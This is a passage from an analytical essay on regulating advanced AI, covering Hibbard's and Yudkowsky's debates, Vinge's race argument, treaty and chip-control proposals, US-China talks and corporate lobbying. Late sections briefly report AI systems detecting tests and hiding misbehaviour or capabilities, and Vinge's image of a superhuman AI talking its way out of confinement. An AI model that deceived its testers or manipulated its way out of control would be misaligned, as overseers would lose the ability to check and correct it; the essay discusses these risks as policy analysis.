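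Hibbard still thought that an outlaw project would be at a disadvantage. In a message before the draft, he argued that outlaws would have to hide their large computers, their experts and their use of the network, while a government project could draw on enormous public resources. He noted that the federal budget was then about $2.3 trillion. He also argued that experts would feud, take bribes and inform on one another.

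Hibbard answered the charge that regulators were stupid by pointing to the clever government employees who had worked on the Manhattan Project or were finding cures for diseases. Regulators would not have to work out each design unaided, because the designer would have to prove it safe. This is a good answer to the complaint that officials could never build such systems themselves. But an inspector still has to tell a sound proof of safety from a persuasive bad one, and neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky knew what a sound proof would look like.

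Hibbard called foreign countries that refused to regulate "a disturbing problem". He hoped that the number of dictatorships would keep falling and that democracies would build a safe AI first because they were richer. China, which is not a democracy, had become America's main competitor in AI by 2026.

All of this assumed a soft takeoff. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and a singularity, giving the public time to become alarmed and politicians time to respond. He accepted that regulation would come too late if events moved too fast for that.

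Hibbard's answer on outlaws deals with people who hide, but it does much less about the organisations he feared most. Nobody can conceal a $5 billion computer for long, but its owner may not need to if lobbyists can get N raised or persuade an agency to grant an exemption. Hibbard wrote that major corporations would cooperate as long as the government enforced the rules aggressively, but the dispute was about whether it would do so against major corporations.

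Giving the work to the government would not solve the problem either. Hibbard had said that governments would build AI to gain political and military power, and his strict plan gave one government a monopoly on AI. He relied on voters and the public movement to keep that government honest, and on treaties to keep its army from using the machines.

### Who owns the $5 billion machines

Hibbard's forecast of who would own the strongest AI has held up better than his value for N. By the spring of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend about $725 billion that year on capital projects, mainly data centres. One of his $5 billion machines would cost roughly $9 billion in today's money, so their combined budget could pay for about 80 of them.

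He also predicted that the dangerous AIs would be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people, and that wealthy organisations would run them. In October 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

OpenAI's history supports him too. It began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, much as the Singularity Institute had. By 2019 it had decided it needed far more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit arm, which allowed Microsoft to invest.

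However, the people who own the buildings do not always decide what the AI does. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from larger companies. Both still count as owners of AI, but a company that can cut off their computers shares some of their control. Counting both groups, perhaps a dozen organisations control the strongest systems, which is enough to support the first premise.

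The premise is weaker for systems slightly behind the best. DeepSeek and other companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. If free models stay six months behind the best, the owners' advantage looks modest at today's pace of progress. But if progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

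Spending figures are less informative about the second premise. Investors who put up hundreds of billions of dollars want a return, and a company can often earn one by making something useful. Investors' interests conflict with the public's when safety costs money or when a product is profitable because it is hard to stop using. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to weigh the public interest against profit. But under Delaware law, which governs both, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

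### Whether to trust the public

Hibbard thought the real reason the Institute opposed regulation was contempt for ordinary people, and as evidence he posted extracts from two messages on his website. In one, Samantha Atkins, who had argued for real justice over business calculation in the Extropians' debate, wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. In the other, Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy". He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

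Atkins's complaint is the weaker of the two, because voters can demand that a nuclear reactor be inspected without knowing how to design one, and can recognize job losses without being good at algebra. Yudkowsky's complaint is more serious, since a confident legislature could require something disastrous. But his own judgement also needed checking, and his plan would have given nobody outside the project the power to check it.

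Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked how the Institute would enforce its design if it rejected government action, and whether it intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. Yudkowsky had already given part of the answer in 2000, when he wrote that all he could do was publish his ideas about Friendly AI and try to be first. In other words, the Institute hoped to keep AI out of the hands of bad owners by becoming a good owner itself. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he was not for sale at any price, but even if that was true, the public would have had to trust him.

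The sociologist James Hughes, whose survey had measured the Extropians' politics, argued Hibbard's side at the Institute's own conference in September 2007. Hughes (2007), in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, made fun of the hope that "three guys in their shorts" in a laboratory would solve all the world's problems. He argued that if people need a licence to drive a car, they should need one for an equally dangerous AI, and that perhaps only governments should own the most powerful kind, as with nuclear weapons. He pointed out that about 40 countries had already agreed in 1996 to control exports of supercomputers and encryption software. He also wanted everyone to get a share of what robots produced, so that the gains would not all go to the owners of capital and a shrinking number of workers.

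Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, thought the singularity was a fantasy but still found the idea politically dangerous. Carrico (2007), in *The Singularity Won't Save You*, argued that people who announce an approaching singularity give themselves an excuse to bypass public debate and ordinary regulation. He was less worried about the believers than about the "cynical incumbent interests" in business and the military that might borrow their language. For example, a company could tell Congress that superintelligence was too urgent and too difficult for elected politicians and should be left to the company. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, made a related argument that developing AI helps establish the corporation as the main authority in society.

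Carrico's warning gives voters a reason to ask what a company wants when it describes its own product as a threat to mankind. It does not show that the danger is imaginary, because people can gain from talk of a real danger, as burglar-alarm salesmen do.

An anonymous commenter on *The Superlative Summary* (2007), on Carrico's blog, noticed that the disagreement was partly about values rather than facts. Carrico treated democracy as good in itself, while the commenter valued it for its results. Yudkowsky's low opinion of Congress is a strong argument against letting Congress decide if only results matter, but a reason to inform Congress better if people have a right to a say in what happens to them. Hibbard appealed to both results and rights. He thought that public control would make AI safer, and that anyone who respected humanity enough to want a safe singularity for it should also ask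 for its consent.

All of his hopes rested on a movement that would need money and publicity, which owners can supply or withhold. He knew that well-organised firms could defeat an inattentive public, because his Standard Oil essay described music and film companies getting the copyright laws they wanted from Congress. The campaign for safe AI also had wealthy supporters, including PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, who became one of the Institute's largest donors.

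Owners do not always win such contests. Hibbard offered car safety as a model. General Motors sent private detectives after Ralph Nader, the consumer movement's best-known campaigner, who had written a book about dangerous cars. In 1966 the company's president had to apologise for this to a Senate committee, and Congress passed a car safety law that September. Nader sued for invasion of privacy, settled for $425,000 and put the money into more campaigning.

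But a company whose AI talks to hundreds of millions of people can hold a private conversation with each of them, which General Motors could not do with Nader's readers. Hibbard expected the public to demand regulation only once machines showed real intelligence, but by then the machines would be intelligent enough to help their owners argue against it.

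## Whether competition and speed put a singularity beyond the reach of law

Hibbard admitted two weaknesses in his plan that were unrelated to greedy owners. Other countries might refuse to regulate AI, and a singularity might arrive before the regulators were ready. The race argument combines these two concerns, and Vernor Vinge had stated the one about competition ten years earlier.

### Vinge's argument against bans

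Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argues that each advance in automation gives whoever adopts it an advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic. If a country forbids such advances, its rivals keep working on them, so the ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge thought this would be true even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it.

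He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable than a machine without them, so human competition would favour the dangerous kind. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, add that developers in a race may refuse to spend time installing and testing controls, or to use controls that slow the system down. If they are right, competition threatens licences as well as bans.

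The argument depends on many capable rivals. If each has a 5% chance of breaking a ban, the chance that somebody breaks it is about 10% with two rivals and 64% with twenty. Vinge based his forecast largely on steady progress in computer hardware, which would have made the means available to many groups. In 2026, perhaps a dozen organisations control the strongest systems.

The argument that competition puts a singularity beyond the reach of law also depends on rivals being able to work unseen. If a country could watch its rival's laboratories, it could keep its own ban for as long as the rival kept one, and threaten to lift it if the rival stopped.

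Vinge's boldest claim was that fear would make no difference, and a simple model can test it. Suppose that two countries can each race to build a superhuman machine or hold back. Winning a race safely is worth 100 to a country, losing one safely costs it 50, and a disaster costs both countries 1,000, whichever of them caused it. These numbers are invented. If p is the chance of disaster, racing against a rival that holds back is worth

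100(1 − p) − 1,000p

which is positive only when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. Below that, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and Vinge is right. If p is 20%, one country can expect these results on average, assuming that two racers are equally likely to win and that two are no more dangerous than one:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −240 |
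| **Race** | −120 | −180 |

A country should now hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, and race if it expects its rival to race. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice unless the rival is more than two-thirds likely to cheat. If p were 10%, a 13% chance of cheating would make racing the better choice.

So fear does matter, but frightened governments still need a way to check on each other. The less frightened they are, the better the checks have to be.

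Vinge left some room for choice. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which something small can trigger, and said people were free to set the initial conditions. A law that influenced how the first systems were built would steer a singularity even if it could not prevent one.

### Relinquishment and its critics

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted to prevent a singularity. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he warned that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology might all copy themselves, and that small groups could misuse them without large facilities or rare materials. He proposed relinquishment, which included limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up on its own in 1969 and a treaty banned in 1972. He knew that relinquishment would require inspections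 on an unprecedented scale.

Max More, co-founder of the Extropians' magazine, replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that less scrupulous people would carry on with the work and leave everyone else defenceless, and that a ban would deny people cures for disease and ageing. The first argument is Vinge's, and the second is a reason not to want a ban but does not show that a ban would fail.

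The precedent Joy cites partly supports More. The Soviet Union signed the treaty on biological weapons and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme to make them. The treaty had no inspectors, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only when scientists defected from it. But the United States did not restart its own programme. The Soviet Union gained no obvious advantage from cheating, whereas a country that cheated on an AI treaty might gain a great deal.

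Joy feared that small groups could do terrible harm without large facilities. That also made his proposal hard to enforce, because inspectors would have no such facilities to look for. The strongest AI of 2026 does need large facilities, so it is a better candidate for a ban than some of the technologies that worried Joy more.

### Yudkowsky's case for a treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 2001 that Congress would produce unworkable rules for AI, but he now thinks that only law can work. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) accepts that a partial ban would just move the work elsewhere, and concludes that the ban must be worldwide.

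He thinks the way to regulate a product depends on whom it could hurt. If it endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would leave the matter to them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, different cities can try different rules. But he expects a superintelligence to kill people on the other side of the planet, so he thinks countries have to deal with it together. He argues that even if data centres were legal only in Iceland, a machine built there could still kill everyone.

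Yudkowsky then argues that smaller measures achieve almost nothing. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it would have bought. Closing 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims, because everyone would still die, slightly later. Yudkowsky was writing after somebody threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He argues that private violence would also fail to stop AI, quite apart from being wrong.

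Under the treaty he wants, governments would collect the expensive specialised chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres, and allow their use only under international supervision. He openly says this would require force, but he wants the force to be predictable, so that anyone can avoid it by obeying, as people avoid prison by paying their taxes.

Yudkowsky says that he grew up with the libertarian lesson that government is violence. He still believes that law rests on force, but he now puts more weight on the difference between predictable and unpredictable force. He also writes that some politicians are more sensible than "angry libertarian literature" had led him to believe. When the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked his opinion, he told them that a machine in another country could kill them just as easily. They later added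 a limit on chip exports.

This is a large change for a man who once challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation. His own answer is now close to Hibbard's chip controls, without the clause about human happiness.

### Detecting, deterring and punishing cheats

Hibbard's reason for watching the chip factories still holds, since a single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips can draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is nearly as much as 60,000 American homes use.

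A small cluster is much easier to hide. A thousand H100s would draw less power than 600 homes and could fit in a warehouse. If they ran at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 4 × 10^17 operations a second, and would take

10^25 / (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds

or about ten months, to reach the amount of training at which the European Union's extra duties begin. The strongest models take much more. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, so inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters every year. Inspectors would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold.

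Whether a country would cheat depends on what its leaders believe about the danger. Yudkowsky points out that the United States and the Soviet Union hated each other and still cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because neither side's leaders expected to enjoy a nuclear war. Superintelligence would be similar only if leaders believed that it would kill them even if their own side built it. A leader who thinks that only the enemy's machine would be dangerous has a reason to build one quickly.

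If diplomacy failed, Yudkowsky would have the treaty's members bomb an illegal data centre with conventional weapons. He wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and he now applies this even to North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear bombs. He doubts it would retaliate with them. A clear threat of this kind might well deter a small country, but it would be far less credible against the United States or China, the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence. The treaty would therefore bind them only as long as they wanted it to.

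The nuclear precedent is also weaker than Yudkowsky suggests. The non-proliferation treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, whereas his treaty would require the leaders in AI to stop. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it now, which most people would call a success. But if even one country built a superintelligence, his treaty would have failed on Yudkowsky's own account. He could reply that decades of delay would be worth having.

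A commenter on the essay objected instead that states can be capricious too. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he is describing an ideal state and that not every country is one. A treaty would still require somebody to supervise the chips, and those supervisors would need to be as predictable as he hopes.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands (Volný, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). The American and Chinese governments discussed AI again in 2026, but not a treaty like Yudkowsky's. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed on a new round of safety talks, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and promised a channel for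 warning each other about incidents. The two official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese write "AI".

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not define an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one told the other.

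Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's official news agency, which reported Xi's more general wish that AI should remain "under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

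Three days before the meeting, the American government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the new rules cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power without buying the hardware. This suggests officials think they can control who rents chips as well as who buys them, which a treaty would also require. But the United States is using its controls to stay ahead, and a treaty would hold it to the same limits as China.

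American controls may also become less effective. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they could still buy because they were trying to develop their own. He thought they were many years behind, though he had an obvious reason to say so. If they catch up, nobody will be able to limit China's supply of chips without China's consent.

In early December 2026 the two countries had a dialogue, a planned channel and an unwritten understanding about weapons. None of these limits how capable an AI system may become. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and that the technology is "almost completely good". In the model above, a president who believes that would set p well below 9% and choose to race.

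Britain hopes to do better when it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies later in December. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a safety "pact" in time for a summit in Manchester in November 2027. He will need both American and Chinese approval, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, an article on the Greek site Enikos that draws on Politico.

### How long the courts take

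Even a government with no foreign rivals might act too slowly. In August 2002, Greg Burch, the Extropy Institute's vice-president, tried to calm members of the Extropians' mailing list who were worried about civil liberties after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A special court had just made the attorney general change his rules for terrorism searches and wiretaps. Burch wrote that constitutional questions usually took two to ten years to settle, and that nobody would know the effect on liberty until the courts had ruled.

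Samantha Atkins replied that the delay could be "utterly fatal for the individuals involved". She said that if the police searched her house and took her away without charge, she would know the effect well before the highest court did.

Both had a point. An appeals court overturned the wiretap ruling that November, so Burch was right that it was too early to judge. But prisoners began to arrive at Guantánamo Bay in January 2002, and they spent more than six years in cells before the Supreme Court confirmed in June 2008 that they had a constitutional right to challenge their detention in court. That delay was well within Burch's range.

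Atkins also thought that everything, even constitutional law to some degree, would speed up as the singularity approached. Some legal work could, since software can search old decisions or draft a bill in minutes. But a defendant still needs time to prepare a case, and American voters choose a new Congress only every two years.

### Eighteen months in Illinois

Laws can also take a long time to take effect after they pass. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits, but the requirement starts only in 2028, about 18 months later.

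Technical progress over that period can be estimated from the length of task that AI can complete. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system finishes half the time. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. If it continued to do so, 18 months would multiply it by

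2^(18/4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23

An AI that could do two days' work when the governor signed the law could do about nine weeks' work when the audits began.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. The length would grow sixfold if it doubled every seven months, as it did on average between 2019 and 2025, but 64-fold if it doubled every three months, which is close to METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024.

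The measure has other limits. Most of the tasks involve software and are easy to score, unlike much real work. A system that succeeds half the time may be useless where mistakes have serious consequences. METR considers its results unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so its current tests could not confirm the forecast of nine weeks. A 23-fold increase in the length of task an AI can handle also does not necessarily make it 23 times as dangerous.

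An auditor in 2028 will examine whatever systems the developer has then, including ones nobody had thought of when the governor signed the audit law, so the law will not be 23 times out of date. If legislators had listed particular tests, some of them might be useless by 2028. The greater problem with the delay is that the law requires no audits for 18 months.

### Laws that need no new vote

Some kinds of law, such as the liability companies already face for carelessness, can apply to a new technology at once. Judges did not wait for new statutes on trains or cars before asking whether railway companies, and later drivers, had taken reasonable care, and they can ask the same about AI developers.

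But courts rule only after the harm and take years to do so, so liability works properly only in a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff lasting a few days, it could influence only the precautions a developer took beforehand. Even that influence might be weak, because a company that expects a singularity next year has little reason to worry about a judgment five years away.

A legislature can also give a regulator the power to act without a new vote. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, the second crash in five months, American regulators grounded the model within three days. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would create a department with this kind of power over AI. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order companies to disconnect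 a dangerous system from the internet. The bill was still in committee in November, and Sanders plans to revive it in January.

Regulators took about three days to ground the 737 MAX after the second of two crashes. That would be fast enough for a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff that lasted less than 100 hours, a regulator would have about the same amount of time to notice the danger, understand it and get an order obeyed.

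Another part of the bill deals more cleverly with the slowness of law. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train an advanced system until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Drug companies also have to wait for permission, so new medicines arrive late when the regulator is slow. If AI developers needed permission too, a slow regulator would delay the technology instead of missing it. People who say that law is too slow usually assume that companies may go ahead in the meantime. Requiring permission would work even in a hard takeoff, provided that the system needed it before the takeoff began, but it would not stop a foreign rival that did not need permission.

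Permission rules have to define what needs permission. The bill would generally cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the head of the department would adjust that number every year. Developers know roughly how many operations they plan to use, so they can ask for permission before training starts. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, defined partly as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI 'catastrophe for humanity'* points out that computers already beat people at some tasks, so regulators would have to decide how many more tasks an AI would have to beat people at before the ban applied.

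A duty that depends on capability also requires somebody to test the system, usually after it has been built. In a soft takeoff, testers can examine each version before the developer makes the next, but in a hard takeoff a system might pass the limit and improve itself several more times before anyone reads the results. It might also hide its capabilities. Yudkowsky notes that recent AI systems can usually tell when they are being tested, and may try to conceal their misbehaviour.

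A duty can take effect quickly if a machine applies it. When the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes, and no official has to decide whether the fall is serious. A similar rule might stop an AI system from training its successor until a fixed time had passed. In Ord's model, such a wait rules out a mathematical singularity. It could also turn a hard takeoff into a softer one. But the rule would need a switch that neither the system nor its owner could bypass.

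Advanced chips could have a built-in off switch. Suppose that every chip needed a new electronic permit each week and stopped working without one. The chips would shut down if officials refused or simply failed to issue the next permits, so officials would not have to detect a hard takeoff or rush to court to stop it. But a takeoff that lasted 100 hours could be over before the permits expired, so chips in the largest clusters might need a new permit every hour.

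Vinge would not have trusted this arrangement to hold a superhuman machine for long. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. In one week of the guards' time, the prisoner would have about 19,000 years to compose "helpful advice" that happened to lead to its release. Chip control is therefore much better at keeping people from building such a machine than at holding an existing one. Manufacturers would also have to put the switch into the chips years in advance, while their largest customers could still lobby against it.

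## How AI companies shape the laws that govern them

Most AI laws, not only those on chips, would have to survive lobbying by the companies they cover. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public, and they have argued for more than fifty years about how often it happens. AI companies have lobbied heavily only since about 2023, but they have already won and lost enough contests to show how much their spending can influence laws.

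### Why small groups beat large ones

The best-known explanation comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires the regulation that governs it, and that the rules work mainly for its benefit. The state can force people to do things, which even the richest company cannot. Stigler listed four favours an industry might want from that power: a subsidy, a barrier against new competitors, help against rival products, and fixed prices.

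He thought an industry often gained more from a barrier to new competitors than from a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it. The American airline regulator of his day had not allowed any new major airline since 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana protected railways by limiting lorries to 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, while allowing 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

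Stigler argued that voters put up with this, even though they vastly outnumber airlines and railways, because learning about such policies takes more effort than it is worth to them. He estimated that limits on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion a year, or about $25 each. Anyone who spent an evening reading about oil quotas and another writing to Congress would almost certainly change nothing, and would save $25 a year at best. But if 50 oil companies shared a gain of $2.5 billion a year, each would get $50 million, more than enough to pay people to work on oil quotas full time.

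Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson for part of this (ProMarket, 2021). A small group can more easily make its members share the cost of a campaign. If one of 50 companies refuses to pay, the other 49 notice, but nobody notices one missing letter out of 200 million.

Stigler wrote that an opposing group can delay or stop the laws an industry wants if the group is also rich and easy to organise. Vets, for example, tended to get licensing laws later in states with a lot of livestock, where farmers had good reason to worry about the price of a vet. He admitted, though, that his statistics on licensing were not robust. Another article on ProMarket lists overclaiming as perhaps his most notable weakness. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the phrase famous.

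The theory fits AI imperfectly. A bad oil quota costs each voter a little, but some people think AI might kill them. They still have Olson's problem, because one more letter makes no more difference when the subject is extinction. People who live next to a planned data centre can organise more easily because there are few of them and they share the same worries about noise and electricity bills. In November 2026, 43 American cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

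### How AI companies lobby

Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, campaign groups and a foundation. Most were in the United States and a few were in Europe. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

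| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Telling officials that regulation would help China win a race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research, or supplying the computers it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained a model |
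| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing how journalists describe AI |

Persuading officials to discuss the wrong problem was the form of influence that came up most often, and it is one of the hardest to see. A company that succeeds at this may never need to oppose a bill. One former staffer said companies liked to argue in the "technical weeds", where they know far more than anyone in Congress and can produce as many statistics as they need.

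Most of the experts who worried about regulatory capture expected it to produce weak rules or none. Only three mentioned companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One thought legal barriers hardly mattered when training a model already cost a billion dollars.

The counts show how many of the 17 experts had noticed each channel, so a channel that 15 mentioned could still have changed fewer laws than one that four mentioned. Four mentioned donations, because the big AI election funds did not exist yet. Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues set a fairly high bar for capture, requiring that a policy go against the public interest and that industry influence be the cause. Lobbying alone does not meet that definition, nor does a bad law that Congress would have passed anyway.

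In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues list 27 mechanisms of capture and find 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. One of the most common excuses that went with them was that regulation stifles innovation. The list is useful for recognizing capture, but the number of instances depends on which stories journalists choose to write, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

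### Whose wishes become law

For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each of which asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income range and among people richer than 90% of the population. They also determined which side 43 powerful interest groups took and whether the government made the change within four years.

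The wishes of middle-income people, taken alone, predicted policy fairly well. But when Gilens and Page put the wishes of middle-income people, the rich and interest groups into one statistical model, the estimated effect of middle-income support fell almost to zero, at 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the rich and 0.56 for interest groups. Newspapers reported that America had become an oligarchy.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, reexamined the same surveys and found that the rich and the middle class agreed about 90% of the time. The majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 proposals. The middle class got its way on 87 of these and the rich on 98, according to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*. Deciding all 185 by coin toss would produce a split at least that uneven nearly half the time.

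Gilens answered this kind of criticism in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, a reply to another critic, Peter Enns. He argued that getting what you want is different from having influence over it. If a child and a parent both want pizza nine nights out of ten, the child eats a lot of pizza without ever choosing dinner. That is a fair point, but it also explains why the dispute is so hard to settle, because when two groups nearly always agree, the data reveal little about which one the government is responding to. In a 2026 exchange on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?*, Enns argued again that policy does respond to the general public and that more political engagement might make it respond more.

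Neither side measured the influence of technology billionaires. Someone at the 90th percentile had a household income of only about $146,000 in 2012. The result for organised interest groups is more relevant to AI companies, and the dispute over affluent people's influence leaves it mostly unaffected. But it is an average over 1,779 proposals, so it is weak evidence of whether AI companies get the AI laws they want.

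### What companies won and lost

Nobody outside the companies knows what they spent on most of the contests below. Lobbying reports in Washington and California list total spending and the bills or subjects lobbied on, but not the amount spent on each. Meta, for example, spent nearly $14 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, on subjects including AI and child safety.

| Law or proposal | What companies wanted | What happened | What else could explain it |
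|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for changes and then cautiously favoured it | The legislature weakened and passed it; the governor vetoed it | Some academics and members of Congress also opposed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic backed it; others preferred federal rules | It became law, without compulsory audits | The governor's expert group had recommended openness about safety |
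| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Investors and trade groups opposed it | It became law, with lower fines and lighter duties | The governor wanted rules like California's |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Several of the largest companies wanted it; Anthropic opposed it | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 | Governors, musicians and child-safety groups fought it |
| EU high-risk duties, 2026 | A two-year pause | A delay of 12 to 16 months | The technical standards were late |
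| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Many preferred one national rule | It became law, with audits from 2028 | Auditors and their standards take time to organise |
| White House accord, 2026 | OpenAI had asked for compulsory national rules | A voluntary agreement | The president disliked regulation anyway |

California's SB 1047, proposed by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required any developer that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write a safety plan, hire auditors and be able to shut the model down. Before the final votes, Wiener made two changes that Anthropic had asked for, dropping a proposed new state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it focused on the size of a model and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

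His explanation may have been sincere, since many people without a stake in an AI company had made the same criticism, but it also suited OpenAI, Google and Meta. The companies had failed to stop the bill in either house of the legislature before one man with presidential ambitions stopped it.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. The companies write the plans themselves and may change them if they publish the changes and give reasons, so a company could lower its own standards and still obey the law.

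SB 53 won over some opponents of the earlier bill, SB 1047, including Dean Ball, who later helped write President Trump's AI plan. He explained in an interview with Robert Wiblin that new "reasoning" models had impressed him in the meantime. He still thought that strict rules written too early might lock a country into the wrong ones. People can prefer a milder law without a company having paid or persuaded them.

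New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 by large majorities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after its sponsors agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of California's SB 53. The rewrite cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting incidents than California, 72 hours instead of 15 days. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring the independent audits that California had dropped.

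Companies had hoped to avoid these state laws through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version and then abandoned it. Tennessee is home to Nashville's music industry and had recently passed a law against using AI to imitate singers' voices. Musicians are the kind of compact group with a lot to lose that Stigler expected to be good at blocking legislation.

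The proposal came closer to passing than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. It had already passed one house, and it nearly survived in the other before the compromise collapsed. Even the senator who had led the campaign for it then voted to remove it. In December, its supporters tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill and failed again.

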